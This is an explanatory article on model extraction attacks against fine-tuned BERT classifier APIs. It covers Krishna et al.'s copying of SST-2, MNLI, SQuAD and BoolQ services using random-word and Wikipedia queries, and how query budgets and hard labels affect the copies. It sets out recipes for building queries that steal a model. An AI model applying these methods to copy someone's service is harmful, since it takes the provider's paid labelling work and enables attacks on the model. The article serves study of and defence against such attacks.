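# Copying fine-tuned BERT classifiers through their APIs with a public pretrained model and random queries

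## How a fine-tuned BERT service works and what it means to copy one

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs. The copyist sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a second model on the pairs, without seeing the original's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained network) or its training data. After Google published BERT, a general-purpose language network, in 2018, developers began to build services on it, and a copyist could download the same network as a starting point. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied simulated services of this kind, even with strings of random words as queries.

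### BERT and its task heads

BERT turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000) and produces one vector per token. Each vector depends on the whole passage, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and "loan". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained the network on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those and had the network predict the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence really followed another. Neither task needs human labelling. They released the code and the trained weights in two main sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large with 24 layers and 340 million.

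A developer who wants a sentiment classifier adds a task head, a small final layer that converts BERT's vectors into answers, and trains the whole network on labelled examples. This second round of training is called fine-tuning. The public network it starts from is the base model, or backbone, and the part below the head is the encoder. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker token in front of every input and use its final vector to represent the whole text. Their classification head is a single matrix with one row per possible answer. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a two-way sentiment head adds 2,048 new numbers to the 340 million that anyone can download.

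Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder as well as the head, so the service's encoder no longer matches the public weights exactly. Some developers may prefer to leave the encoder frozen. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on finding names in text. With BERT-base, the fine-tuned model scored 96.4 on the development set and the best frozen version scored 96.1, though the frozen version had a larger head, a two-layer recurrent network. The choice matters for copying because only the head is private when the encoder is frozen.

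The head's raw outputs are logits, one score per answer. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become 7.39 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities because only the difference between the logits matters. Someone who sees the probabilities can calculate that difference but not the logits themselves.

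### Selling answers through an API

Companies often sell access to such a model without releasing it. The customer's program sends a text to an API (application programming interface) and gets back an answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as machine learning as a service, in which cloud providers typically charge per query and their APIs usually reveal neither the model's architecture nor its parameters.

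When a service is built on BERT, much of what the provider has to protect is its labelled data. Fine-tuning costs little by comparison. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper from the pretrained weights in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips. Labelling requires human work, and Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) call the annotation for *BoolQ* "quite expensive" because annotators had to search entire Wikipedia articles for the evidence behind each answer. Someone who trains a copy on the service's answers gets a substitute for those labels for the price of the queries.

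One motive for copying a classifier is to save money. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists two more. A copy may leak information about private training data, and someone with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can use it to look for messages that the original fails to catch.

Let *g* be the victim model, the fine-tuned model behind the API. It applies the encoder and then the head, so *g*(*x*) = head(encoder(*x*)) for an input *x*. The attacker sends queries *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, records the pairs (*x*, *g*(*x*)), and trains their own base model on them to get the extracted model, *g*′. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the training goal as choosing, from the available models, the one with the smallest total discrepancy between its outputs and the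 recorded ones. The extracted model's parameters don't have to match the victim's. Recovering those parameters is harder, and the survey classes it separately.

How much someone copying the model learns from each query depends on what the API returns. It can return soft labels, which are the probabilities of all the classes, or a hard label, which is only the most likely class. If a service rates one review 99% positive and another 55% positive, both get the same hard label, so the person copying the model can't see that the second review is probably close to the boundary between the classes.

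The query budget is the number of queries the attacker sends to the victim. Researchers usually express it relative to the size of the victim's training set, so "1x" means as many queries as the victim had training examples and "0.1x" means a tenth as many. If a copy trained at 1x performs worse than the victim, the cause is the quality of the inputs or of the victim's answers, or the attacker's choice of base model, rather than a shortage of examples.

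### The four tasks

Krishna and colleagues built their victims from four public datasets, and later studies reuse several of them.

SST-2 is a sentiment classification task in which the input is a piece of a film review and the answer is positive or negative. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a large public repository of models and data, is titled *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* and lists 67,349 training examples and 872 validation sentences. One positive example is "the production design , score and choreography are simply intoxicating". Many training examples are only fragments, such as "overbearing and over-the-top" (negative), because human judges labelled the phrases inside each sentence as well as the whole sentence. Researchers typically report their scores on the validation set because the organisers of *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that includes SST-2, do not publish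 the test labels. The validation set is small, so one percentage point is about nine sentences. For a model that gets 93% right, random variation in which sentences were chosen is alone enough to produce a standard error of nearly one point.

MNLI (MultiNLI) tests inference between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. In one pair from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, although one annotator chose entailment. Individual annotators matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, which is useful context for model scores in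 the eighties.

In the SQuAD task, the model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and must mark the span of text that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes an example with a paragraph on rain and snow and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", where the answer is the single word "gravity". BERT's head for this task has two vectors, one that scores every token as a possible start of the answer and one that scores every token as a possible end. The model returns the highest-scoring span.

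SQuAD has two scores because a predicted span can be partly right. Exact match counts an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, where precision is the share of predicted words that are in the reference and recall is the share of reference words that are in the prediction. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues mention the answers "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference and the shorter one is the prediction, exact match is 0. The reference has four words without its article, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, falling short of 100 mostly because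 they disagreed about inessential words.

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google's search engine, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. For example, "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" is paired with a passage on the Great Storm of 1987, and the answer is yes. Of the four classifiers, the BoolQ one is the hardest to copy well. Its accuracy is also the easiest to misread, because about 62% of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores 62%. Clark and colleagues reached 80.4% with their best model, which they trained on MNLI first, against 90% for human annotators.

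A 1x attack on MNLI uses over forty times as many queries as a 1x attack on BoolQ. Krishna and colleagues used the query counts below.

| Task | Input | Answer | Queries at 1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentence or phrase | positive or negative | 67,349 |
| MNLI | two sentences | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 392,702 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | paragraph and question | span of the paragraph | 87,599 |
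| BoolQ | paragraph and question | yes or no | 9,427 |

### Accuracy and agreement

A copy can succeed in accuracy or in agreement with the victim. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer on the task's real test inputs. Agreement is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong.

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
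| Correct answer | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Victim | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| First copy | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Second copy | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | + |

Suppose the victim model labels ten reviews and gets eight right. One copy also gets eight right but makes its mistakes on different reviews, so it matches the victim on only six. A second copy gets seven right but matches the victim on nine, because it repeats both of the victim's mistakes and makes only one other. A competitor who wants a working product would take the first copy, while someone looking for inputs that fool the victim would want the second.

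High agreement is also weaker evidence of copying when both models are accurate. If two unrelated sentiment classifiers are each right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 87% of inputs (both right on 86.5%, both wrong on 0.5%). Agreement depends on the inputs too, so Tramèr and colleagues measured it twice, once on data like the victim's training data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. They call the measure "extraction accuracy", while recent surveys call it "fidelity".

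### What researchers expected before 2019

Early attacks succeeded against small models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks, including models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning company. For a logistic regression, the service returns a probability, from which the attacker can compute a weighted sum of the input's *d* features plus a constant. Each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant, and *d* + 1 random queries normally suffice to solve for all of them. One model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and the copy matched it on every input they tested. When a service returned only labels, without probabilities, attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

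That arithmetic looks unworkable for a network with 340 million parameters. Researchers who attacked larger models trained imitations instead. Krishna and colleagues report in their review of this work that most of it concerned image classifiers, and that large-scale attacks needed at least a little coherent data related to the task. They found only one earlier attempt on language models, by Pal and colleagues in 2019, which used natural sentences to copy one-layer networks that took a single text as input. Random noise had worked against very small models and, in one 2019 study, against a modest image network. But deeper networks tended to give nearly every noise input the same answer, which leaves a copyist little to learn from.

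BERT weakened the reasoning behind these expectations because the attacker no longer starts from nothing. If the victim was fine-tuned from a public model, the attacker has the same pretrained weights, which contain most of the victim's knowledge of language, and needs queries only to learn what fine-tuning added. Measuring how much this reduces the number of queries and improves the copy requires a comparison with copies that start without pretraining. For a provider who can conceal which base model it used, it matters more how much of this advantage remains when the attacker guesses wrong. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because an attacker who happens to pick a stronger base model than the victim's may end up with a model that is more accurate but a worse copy.

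## The original experiment: four BERT services copied with nonsense and Wikipedia text

Krishna and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, not a company's product. They fine-tuned four BERT-large models on the public training sets for SST-2, MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ, treated each model as a service that returns only answers, and tried to copy it. Krishna did the work during an internship at Google. The paper appeared in October 2019, and the team presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

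### The simulated attacker

The attacker in this experiment knows the task, the format of its inputs and the list of possible answers. They also know the victim's base model and start from the same public BERT-large weights. They have no real examples of the task, from the victim's training data or elsewhere. The simulated service returns a probability for every answer on SST-2, MNLI and BoolQ, and a span of text on SQuAD.

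Fine-tuning BERT-large on the victim's answers is close to distillation, a standard technique in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Krishna and Papernot, who co-wrote the original paper, explain the differences in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* Someone distilling a model usually has its training data, or data like it, and can see its probabilities and sometimes its internal vectors. They also want a smaller model. A copyist often sees only the top answer, has to invent the inputs, and doesn't mind if the copy is as large as the original.

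The experiment queried the services with nonsense and with Wikipedia text. The nonsense queries were random words drawn from the vocabulary of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and strung together with no regard for grammar. One query to the sentiment service was "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration", which the service rated 85% positive.

Wikipedia queries began as real sentences or paragraphs from the same collection. For SST-2 and MNLI, the rarer words were then replaced with random common ones, which garbled many of the sentences. The victim sentiment model could only choose between "positive" and "negative", and it gave "The hamlet was established in Light" a 99.99% probability of being positive. The SQuAD and BoolQ paragraphs stayed intact, but the questions about them were nonsense in both conditions.

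### Why two-part inputs needed a rule

A sentiment classifier takes a single text, but the other three tasks take two, and the answer depends on how the two texts relate. If an attacker draws an MNLI premise and hypothesis independently, they are almost unrelated, and the victim nearly always predicts "neutral" or "contradiction". The copy is then trained on hardly any examples of entailment.

The authors dealt with this by using the premise as the hypothesis, with a few words replaced by random ones. The victim's answers then spread across all three labels. The authors tried several rules before choosing this one, and the results differed widely. The table gives the accuracy of the copies on real MNLI pairs, where random guessing would score about 33%.

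| How the hypothesis was made | Random-word premise | Wikipedia premise |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Premise with its words shuffled | 66.6% | 56.1% |
| Premise with a few words replaced | 78.1% | 76.0% |

Shuffling fails in the opposite way from independent drawing, because the two texts share every word, so the victim mostly predicts "entailment". The relationship between the two parts affected the copy's quality far more than whether either part made sense. Two unrelated but grammatical Wikipedia sentences produced a much worse copy than a meaningless string paired with a slightly changed version of itself.

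For SQuAD and BoolQ, the authors built each question from words in the passage and put a typical opening word such as "what" in front. SQuAD questions also got a question mark. Without the opening word and question mark, F1 on SQuAD fell from 79.1 to 71.0 for the random-word copy and from 86.1 to 81.7 for the Wikipedia copy.

One weakness of this part of the design is that the authors compared their query recipes by scoring the copies on the real development sets, the same sets they used for their main results. An attacker with no real examples couldn't rank recipes this way. On MNLI this probably had a limited effect on the headline numbers, because every recipe that replaced one to four words of the premise gave a copy that scored between 72.8% and 78.1%. The authors also didn't use the best MNLI recipe in the table, which drew on MNLI's own vocabulary and gave the 78.1% copy. They used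 a Wikipedia vocabulary instead, and that copy scored 76.3%. But an attacker who had to guess the rule for building queries, and guessed badly, could have ended up more than twenty points lower.

### Results with as many queries as training examples

In the main comparison, each copy trained on as many queries as its victim had training examples. The accuracy and agreement figures below are for each task's real development set, and for SQuAD both are F1 scores.

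| Task | Victim's accuracy | Random-word copy: accuracy | Random-word copy: agreement | Wikipedia copy: accuracy | Wikipedia copy: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 85.8% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 76.1% | failed to converge | – | 66.8% | 72.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the best copies are "only slightly worse than the victim model". That is fair for sentiment, where the random-word copy made about 26 more mistakes than the victim over the 872 development sentences, and the Wikipedia copy about 15 more. With one figure per condition and no error bars, the 11-sentence gap between the copies is weak evidence that Wikipedia text works better. The phrase is generous for MNLI, where the victim gets about 14 pairs in 100 wrong, the Wikipedia copy 22 and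 the random-word copy 24.

The kind of text made the most difference on SQuAD, where Wikipedia paragraphs gave the copy an F1 score 7 points higher than random words did. The gain was 1.3 points on SST-2 and 1.5 on MNLI. SQuAD's own paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, so the attacker was using text much like the victim's training data. A copy trained on nonsense questions about SQuAD's real training paragraphs found the exact answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% using paragraphs from WikiText-103 and 83.9% for the victim. Having the victim's actual paragraphs would therefore have helped the attacker very little, and the nonsense questions are the most likely cause of most of the remaining gap.

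The copies repeat some of the victim's mistakes on SST-2 and MNLI, because agreement is a few points higher than accuracy. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so the number of repeated mistakes can be calculated from the victim's accuracy, the copy's accuracy and their agreement. The victim got about 60 sentences wrong. The random-word copy repeated roughly 42 of those mistakes and added about 44 of its own. The Wikipedia copy repeated about 45 and added about 30.

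The repeated mistakes are not clear evidence of copying, because the paper has no SST-2 baseline to compare them with. Some sentences are hard for any model, and a few may have doubtful labels, so two BERT-large classifiers trained independently would also share errors. For SQuAD, the paper does have a baseline. Five victims trained on the same real data with different random seeds agreed with each other at 90.4 F1 on the development questions. The Wikipedia copy agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1, so it resembled the victim less than a second model trained on the victim's data would have.

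The random-word SQuAD copy is the only one in the table whose agreement with the victim is lower than its accuracy (78.1 against 79.1). This is probably partly because accuracy counts the best match among a question's reference answers, whereas agreement compares the prediction with the victim's single span. The random-word copy's answer exactly matched the victim's on 66.3% of the questions, and the Wikipedia copy's did on 77.6%.

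### Where random words failed

On BoolQ, the random-word attack produced no usable copy because training failed to converge, and the results omit that row. A footnote gives two possible reasons. The first is that a yes/no answer carries little information for such a complex task. The second is that the victim model was itself weak, scoring 76.1% when always answering "yes" scores 62.1%.

Two-way answers cannot be the whole explanation, because SST-2 has them too and random words worked there. The tasks also differ in how much of the answer a model can find in individual words. A sentiment classifier can often rely on words like "intoxicating" and "overbearing", while a BoolQ model has to work out whether a passage supports a claim. In the BoolQ dataset paper, Clark and colleagues found that simple features such as word overlap between question and passage could not beat the score from always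 answering yes. The BoolQ attack also used by far the fewest queries, about a seventh of the SST-2 number. No reported experiment separates these explanations, so the failure shows that random words do not always work, but a provider can't use it to determine which services are safe from them.

The Wikipedia copy of BoolQ was less successful than its 66.8% in the table suggests. Always answering "yes" would score only 4.7 points lower, while the victim is 14 points above that baseline. In the BoolQ paper, Clark and colleagues gave BERT-large the passages without the questions, and it still reached 66.7% on the development set, about the same as the copy, because some kinds of passage go with "yes" more often than others. The copy may still have used the questions, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it did. In the same paper, a much smaller network with no BERT-style pretraining reached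 69.6% after training on the real questions. So on this task, an attacker with BERT-large got lower accuracy from 9,427 of the victim's answers than a developer without it got from the same number of real labelled questions. A far larger number of queries narrowed the gap.

Clark and colleagues tested their pretrained models on BoolQ without fine-tuning them on it, and none did better than always giving the most common answer. Any accuracy the copy had above that level therefore came from the victim's answers, not the public weights.

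### When the service returns only its top answer

A provider might hide a classifier's probabilities to protect it from being copied. This made copying slower but not impossible for the small models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2016. Krishna and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia attacks on the three classification tasks using only the predicted labels, with the same query budgets.

| Task | Soft labels: accuracy | Hard labels: accuracy | Soft labels: agreement | Hard labels: agreement |
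|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MNLI | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| BoolQ | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

Without the probabilities, accuracy fell by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points. The 0.1-point drop, on SST-2, amounts to one fewer sentence classified correctly. Agreement fell slightly on two tasks and rose slightly on BoolQ. The authors concluded that access to the probabilities "is not crucial for model extraction" and that hiding them is not a viable defence.

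The arithmetic of training makes it clear why the loss can be so small. The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, compares the victim's probabilities *g*(*x*) with the copy's probabilities *g*′(*x*) for each possible answer *k*:

loss = −Σₖ *g*(*x*)ₖ · log *g*′(*x*)ₖ

A hard label assigns 1 to the victim's top answer and 0 to every other answer, so only one term of the sum remains. When the victim gives its top answer a probability of 99.9%, the soft-label and hard-label losses are almost identical, and the attacker loses very little by using hard labels. When that probability is 77%, soft labels train the copy to match it, while hard labels push the copy's probability towards 100%.

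In the paper's printed examples, the victim model usually gives its top answer to a Wikipedia query a probability above 98%. This holds for all four MNLI examples and four of the six SST-2 (sentiment) examples. For random-word queries to the sentiment service, the top probability is between 76% and 87% in four of the six examples. A dozen examples picked for a paper are weak evidence, but they suggest that probabilities would matter more to an attacker who uses nonsense. The hard-label test used only Wikipedia queries and only the full 1x budget. Krishna and Papernot later wrote for a general audience that top answers are enough for extraction and illustrated this with random-word queries, a combination that the paper's results do not cover.

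The practical conclusion for providers still mostly holds. Someone with a few tens of thousands of Wikipedia sentences can copy a sentiment classifier about as well from labels as from probabilities. These runs don't show whether hiding probabilities would slow down an attacker with a much smaller query budget, for whom each answer counts for more. The SQuAD result gives the paper's view some further support, since that service returned only a span of text and the Wikipedia copy still reached 95% of the victim's F1.

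### A copy that does the task without being the same function

All the agreement figures so far come from real task inputs. For the SQuAD copies, agreement was much lower on held-out queries of the kind each copy had trained on. The Wikipedia copy agreed with the victim at 59.2 F1 on held-out Wikipedia queries, and the random-word copy at 50.5 F1 on held-out random-word queries.

This seems odd because models normally do best on inputs like their training data. The copies had trained on tens of thousands of queries from exactly these sources, yet they matched the victim much better on real SQuAD questions, which they had never seen.

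Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define agreement, or fidelity, relative to a distribution *D* of inputs, as the probability that the two models give the same top answer:

fidelity on *D* = Pr[top answer of *g*′(*x*) = top answer of *g*(*x*)], for *x* drawn from *D*

A copy can therefore have high fidelity on film reviews and low fidelity on random words, and both figures are equally correct. The most demanding goal an attacker can reach from inputs and outputs alone is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. The SQuAD copies are far from functionally equivalent to the original, as Krishna and colleagues say.

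Jagielski and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why. They trained copies of an image classifier on one fixed set of its answers and varied only the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images but 60.2% on images made of random pixel values. Even when they fixed every random choice they could control, leaving only small variations in the graphics hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose only to 93.7% and 65.7%. Far from real data, a trained network's answers depend heavily on random variation in training, so a copyist who has the victim's answers but cannot repeat that variation will not reliably match the victim on such inputs.

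The five SQuAD victims behaved in the same way. They agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real questions, but only at 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random-word ones. The copies' scores of 59.2 and 50.5 therefore look less like a failure of the attack, since each copy was somewhat closer to its victim on nonsense than the victims were to one another. The comparison is loose because the paper doesn't state whether both measurements used the same sample of queries. But it makes sense that a model trained on the victim's answers to nonsense would learn some of the victim's behavior there, and that a model trained only on real questions wouldn't.

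This matters little to a competitor who wants a question-answering product, since customers won't ask about strings of random words. It matters more to someone looking for inputs that fool the victim, because Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity makes such an attack more effective. Krishna and colleagues did not test their copies for this purpose.

Later papers sometimes blur the distinction. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on defending language models, summarises the 2019 result as extraction "with high fidelity". That is reasonable for the SST-2 copies, which matched the victim on 93 to 95% of real sentences. It is a poor description of the MNLI copies, which disagreed with the victim on about one pair in five, and it is wrong for the SQuAD copies on anything other than real questions.

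### What a simulated service can and cannot show

The researchers built the victim models themselves, so they knew each one's accuracy and training set size. They could therefore measure how much of a victim's accuracy a copy recovered, and match the number of queries to the size of the training set. They could also train the same victim five times to see how much versions differ without any copying, or change one feature of the queries while keeping everything else the same. The comparison between independent and altered hypotheses, for instance, would be hard to run on a commercial service whose test scores and training data are secret.

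The same control also made the attacker's job easier. The victims were trained on well-known public datasets with clear labels and a small, fixed set of answers. A company's own classifier might sort insurance claims into forty categories that only its staff understand, and these experiments don't show how well random words would work for copying it. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the attacker's text came from Wikipedia, as did the victim's. The simulated service also answered every query, however strange, and did not change during the experiments.

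Above all, the researchers chose both the attacker's and the victim's base model, and used BERT-large for both in every result in this section. A real attacker would have to guess the victim's model. The researchers varied this in separate runs on MNLI and SQuAD. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) also relies mainly on "simulated experiments" and gives the attacker the same pretrained BERT that the victim used. But it notes that API owners tend to train on in-house data, so an attacker will rarely know what the victim's training text looked like. Its attacks therefore include queries from other domains as well as from the victim's own.

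Some of the simplifications may instead make the scores too low. Krishna and Papernot describe their attacks as simple and say readers should treat them as "lower bounds" on what a more sophisticated attacker could do, for example one who chose each new query based on earlier answers. They tried a few such methods early on with limited success, because the usual ones gradually nudge an input towards the boundary between two answers, and words cannot change gradually as pixels can. A cleverer attacker with the same knowledge might therefore score higher, but an equally simple attacker who knew less might score lower.

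## How accuracy grows with the number of queries

In the main 2019 comparison, each copy trained on as many queries as its victim had training examples. Because an attacker might have money for fewer queries or the patience to send many more, Krishna and colleagues repeated the attacks with between a tenth and ten times that number, keeping BERT-large as both victim and copy.

### From 0.1x to 10x

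The table gives accuracy on each task's real development set (F1 for SQuAD). The "real examples" rows show BERT-large's score after training on that share of the task's own labelled data.

| Task | Training material | 0.1x | 0.2x | 0.5x | 1x | 2x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Real examples | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | – | – | – |
| | Wikipedia text | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
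| | Random words | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| MNLI | Real examples | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | – | – | – |
| | Wikipedia text | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| | Random words | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Real examples | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| | Wikipedia text | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
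| | Random words | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| BoolQ | Real examples | 63.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 76.1 | – | – | – |
| | Wikipedia text | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

Accuracy levels off earliest on the sentiment task. With the smallest budget, about 6,700 queries, the copy trained on Wikipedia text reached 89.6%, and from 0.5x onwards it stayed between 91.2% and 91.7%. Random words gave only 75.9% at the smallest budget, but 87.5% when the budget was doubled to about 13,500 queries.

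On MNLI, raising the number of queries from 0.1x to 1x added 9.8 points to the Wikipedia copy's accuracy, but raising it from 1x to 10x added only 1.5. Both kinds of query did slightly worse at 10x than at 5x. Drops like these, the largest of which is 0.9 points, give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The copies stopped improving about six points below the victim's accuracy. One likely reason is that the hypothesis in each query repeats the premise except for three words. Millions of extra queries add more such pairs, but real MNLI pairs usually look quite different.

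On SQuAD, the copy's F1 was still rising at 10x. Between 0.1x and 10x, it rose from 60.6 to 85.8 with random words and from 72.4 to 89.4 with Wikipedia text, which is 1.2 points below the victim. The gap between the two kinds of query shrank from 11.8 points to 3.6, and it also shrank on SST-2 and MNLI. Using random words instead of Wikipedia text therefore lowers the copy's accuracy much more when queries are scarce than when they are plentiful.

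BoolQ accuracy rose slowly. At 0.1x the Wikipedia copy scored 62.1%, the same as always answering "yes". This was the only attack extended to 50x, or 471,350 queries, where it reached 72.7%, 3.4 points below the victim. Agreement with the victim grew faster than accuracy, from 72.5% at 1x to 84.7% at 50x. As on SST-2, repeated mistakes can be counted because there are only two possible answers. Between 1x and 50x, the share of questions that the victim got right and the copy got wrong fell from about 18% to 9%, and the share of the victim's mistakes that the copy repeated rose from about 62% to 75%. The sweep has no agreement figures for the other tasks, so those copies may have kept growing more similar to their victims after their accuracy stopped rising.

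*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on large language models that write text, also found that more queries do not always produce a better copy. As the budget grew from 100 to 10,000 queries, the copies from one of the four attacks became slightly more capable and those from another stayed about the same. The copies from the other two got worse, in one case sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. These attacks collect long written answers, so the result does not carry over directly to a sentiment classifier.

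An attacker with no real test examples would not know that their MNLI copy had stopped improving at 5x. They also would not know how many queries 5x is, because the size of the victim's training set is private.

### Queries compared with real labelled examples

Krishna and colleagues report the "real examples" rows but do not discuss how they compare with the copies. BERT-large trained on a tenth of MNLI's training set, about 39,000 labelled pairs, scores 81.9%. The copy trained on 3.9 million Wikipedia queries, a hundred times as many, scores 79.3%.

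The next table shows the smallest query budget in the sweep at which a copy matched the accuracy of a model trained on a tenth of the real data.

| Task | Real examples (a tenth) | Score | Wikipedia queries needed | Random-word queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,735 | 90.4% | about 13,500 | about 135,000 |
| MNLI | 39,270 | 81.9% | more than 3.9 million | more than 3.9 million |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 8,760 | 84.1 F1 | about 88,000 | about 438,000 |

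On SQuAD, reaching the same accuracy took about 50 times as many random-word queries as real questions with human answers, and about ten times as many Wikipedia queries, or slightly fewer. The SST-2 figures are less precise because a difference of 0.2 points is only two sentences. At 0.1x, the Wikipedia copy was already within seven sentences of the model trained on real data. A tenth of BoolQ's training set is too small for a useful comparison, because the resulting model barely beats always answering "yes". Training on half of it, about 4,700 questions, gives 69.9% accuracy, and the Wikipedia copy needed 94,000 queries to pass that.

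A real example differs from a query in both its text and the source of its label, so the table cannot show which of the two matters. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) separated them in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI as the victim and gave the attacker a random share of its training inputs without the labels. When the victim labelled these inputs, the copy reached 77.85% accuracy with 10% of them and 81.94% with 50%, against 83.64% for the victim. Copies trained on the victim's probabilities, its top answers or the true labels performed almost equally well and learned at about the same speed.

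Two other results agree with theirs. Krishna and colleagues trained a small network without BERT-style pretraining on SQuAD's real questions, and it scored 79.6 F1 when trained on the human answers and 79.5 when trained on the victim's. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, queried four victims with the victims' own training texts, and the copies scored from 0.3 points below their victims to 1 point above. The victim's labels are about as good as human ones, so random-word queries are weaker because of their text.

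The attack therefore saves the work of collecting and labelling task data, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. For the same accuracy it usually needs more of them. Shafran and colleagues express the trade as a comparison of costs, which in simplified form is:

queries × (price per query + cost of finding the input) < examples × (price per label + cost of finding the example)

Random words are free, but the queries may not be. Matching the accuracy of a model trained on a tenth of SQuAD's data with random-word queries saves money only if each query costs less than about a fiftieth of the cost of collecting and labelling a question. The paper gives the example of an image task with 60,000 pictures, which would cost about $2,400 to label. An attack that needs 20 million artificial queries is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012.

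The paper concludes that the practical threat from model extraction "is often exaggerated". This is persuasive for ordinary photographs, which anyone can hire people to label, but less so where labels need expertise, and the paper names medical data as an exception. The comparison also counts a copy as successful only if it comes close to the victim's accuracy, but a competitor with no labelled data may be content with 78% on MNLI.

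Most papers count only queries, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the query budget (the number of calls) from the data budget (the number of different inputs the attacker has). An attacker who generates random words can never run out of inputs, so only the number of calls limits them, while one who relies on real film reviews may run out of text first. Limiting or charging for calls would therefore constrain the first attacker but may hardly affect the second.

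### Reviews and news as query text

An attacker can also query with ordinary writing from a related source, which is closer to the victim's training texts than random words are. He et al. tested this on two sentiment classifiers, trained on Yelp and American Trustpilot reviews, and two topic classifiers, trained on AG News articles and blog posts. They queried each with Amazon reviews and, separately, with articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The APIs returned probabilities, and the victims and the copies started from the same public BERT. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

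| Victim's data (queries at 1x) | Victim's accuracy | Query text | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (520,000) | 95.6 | Reviews | 92.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| | | News | 88.2 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
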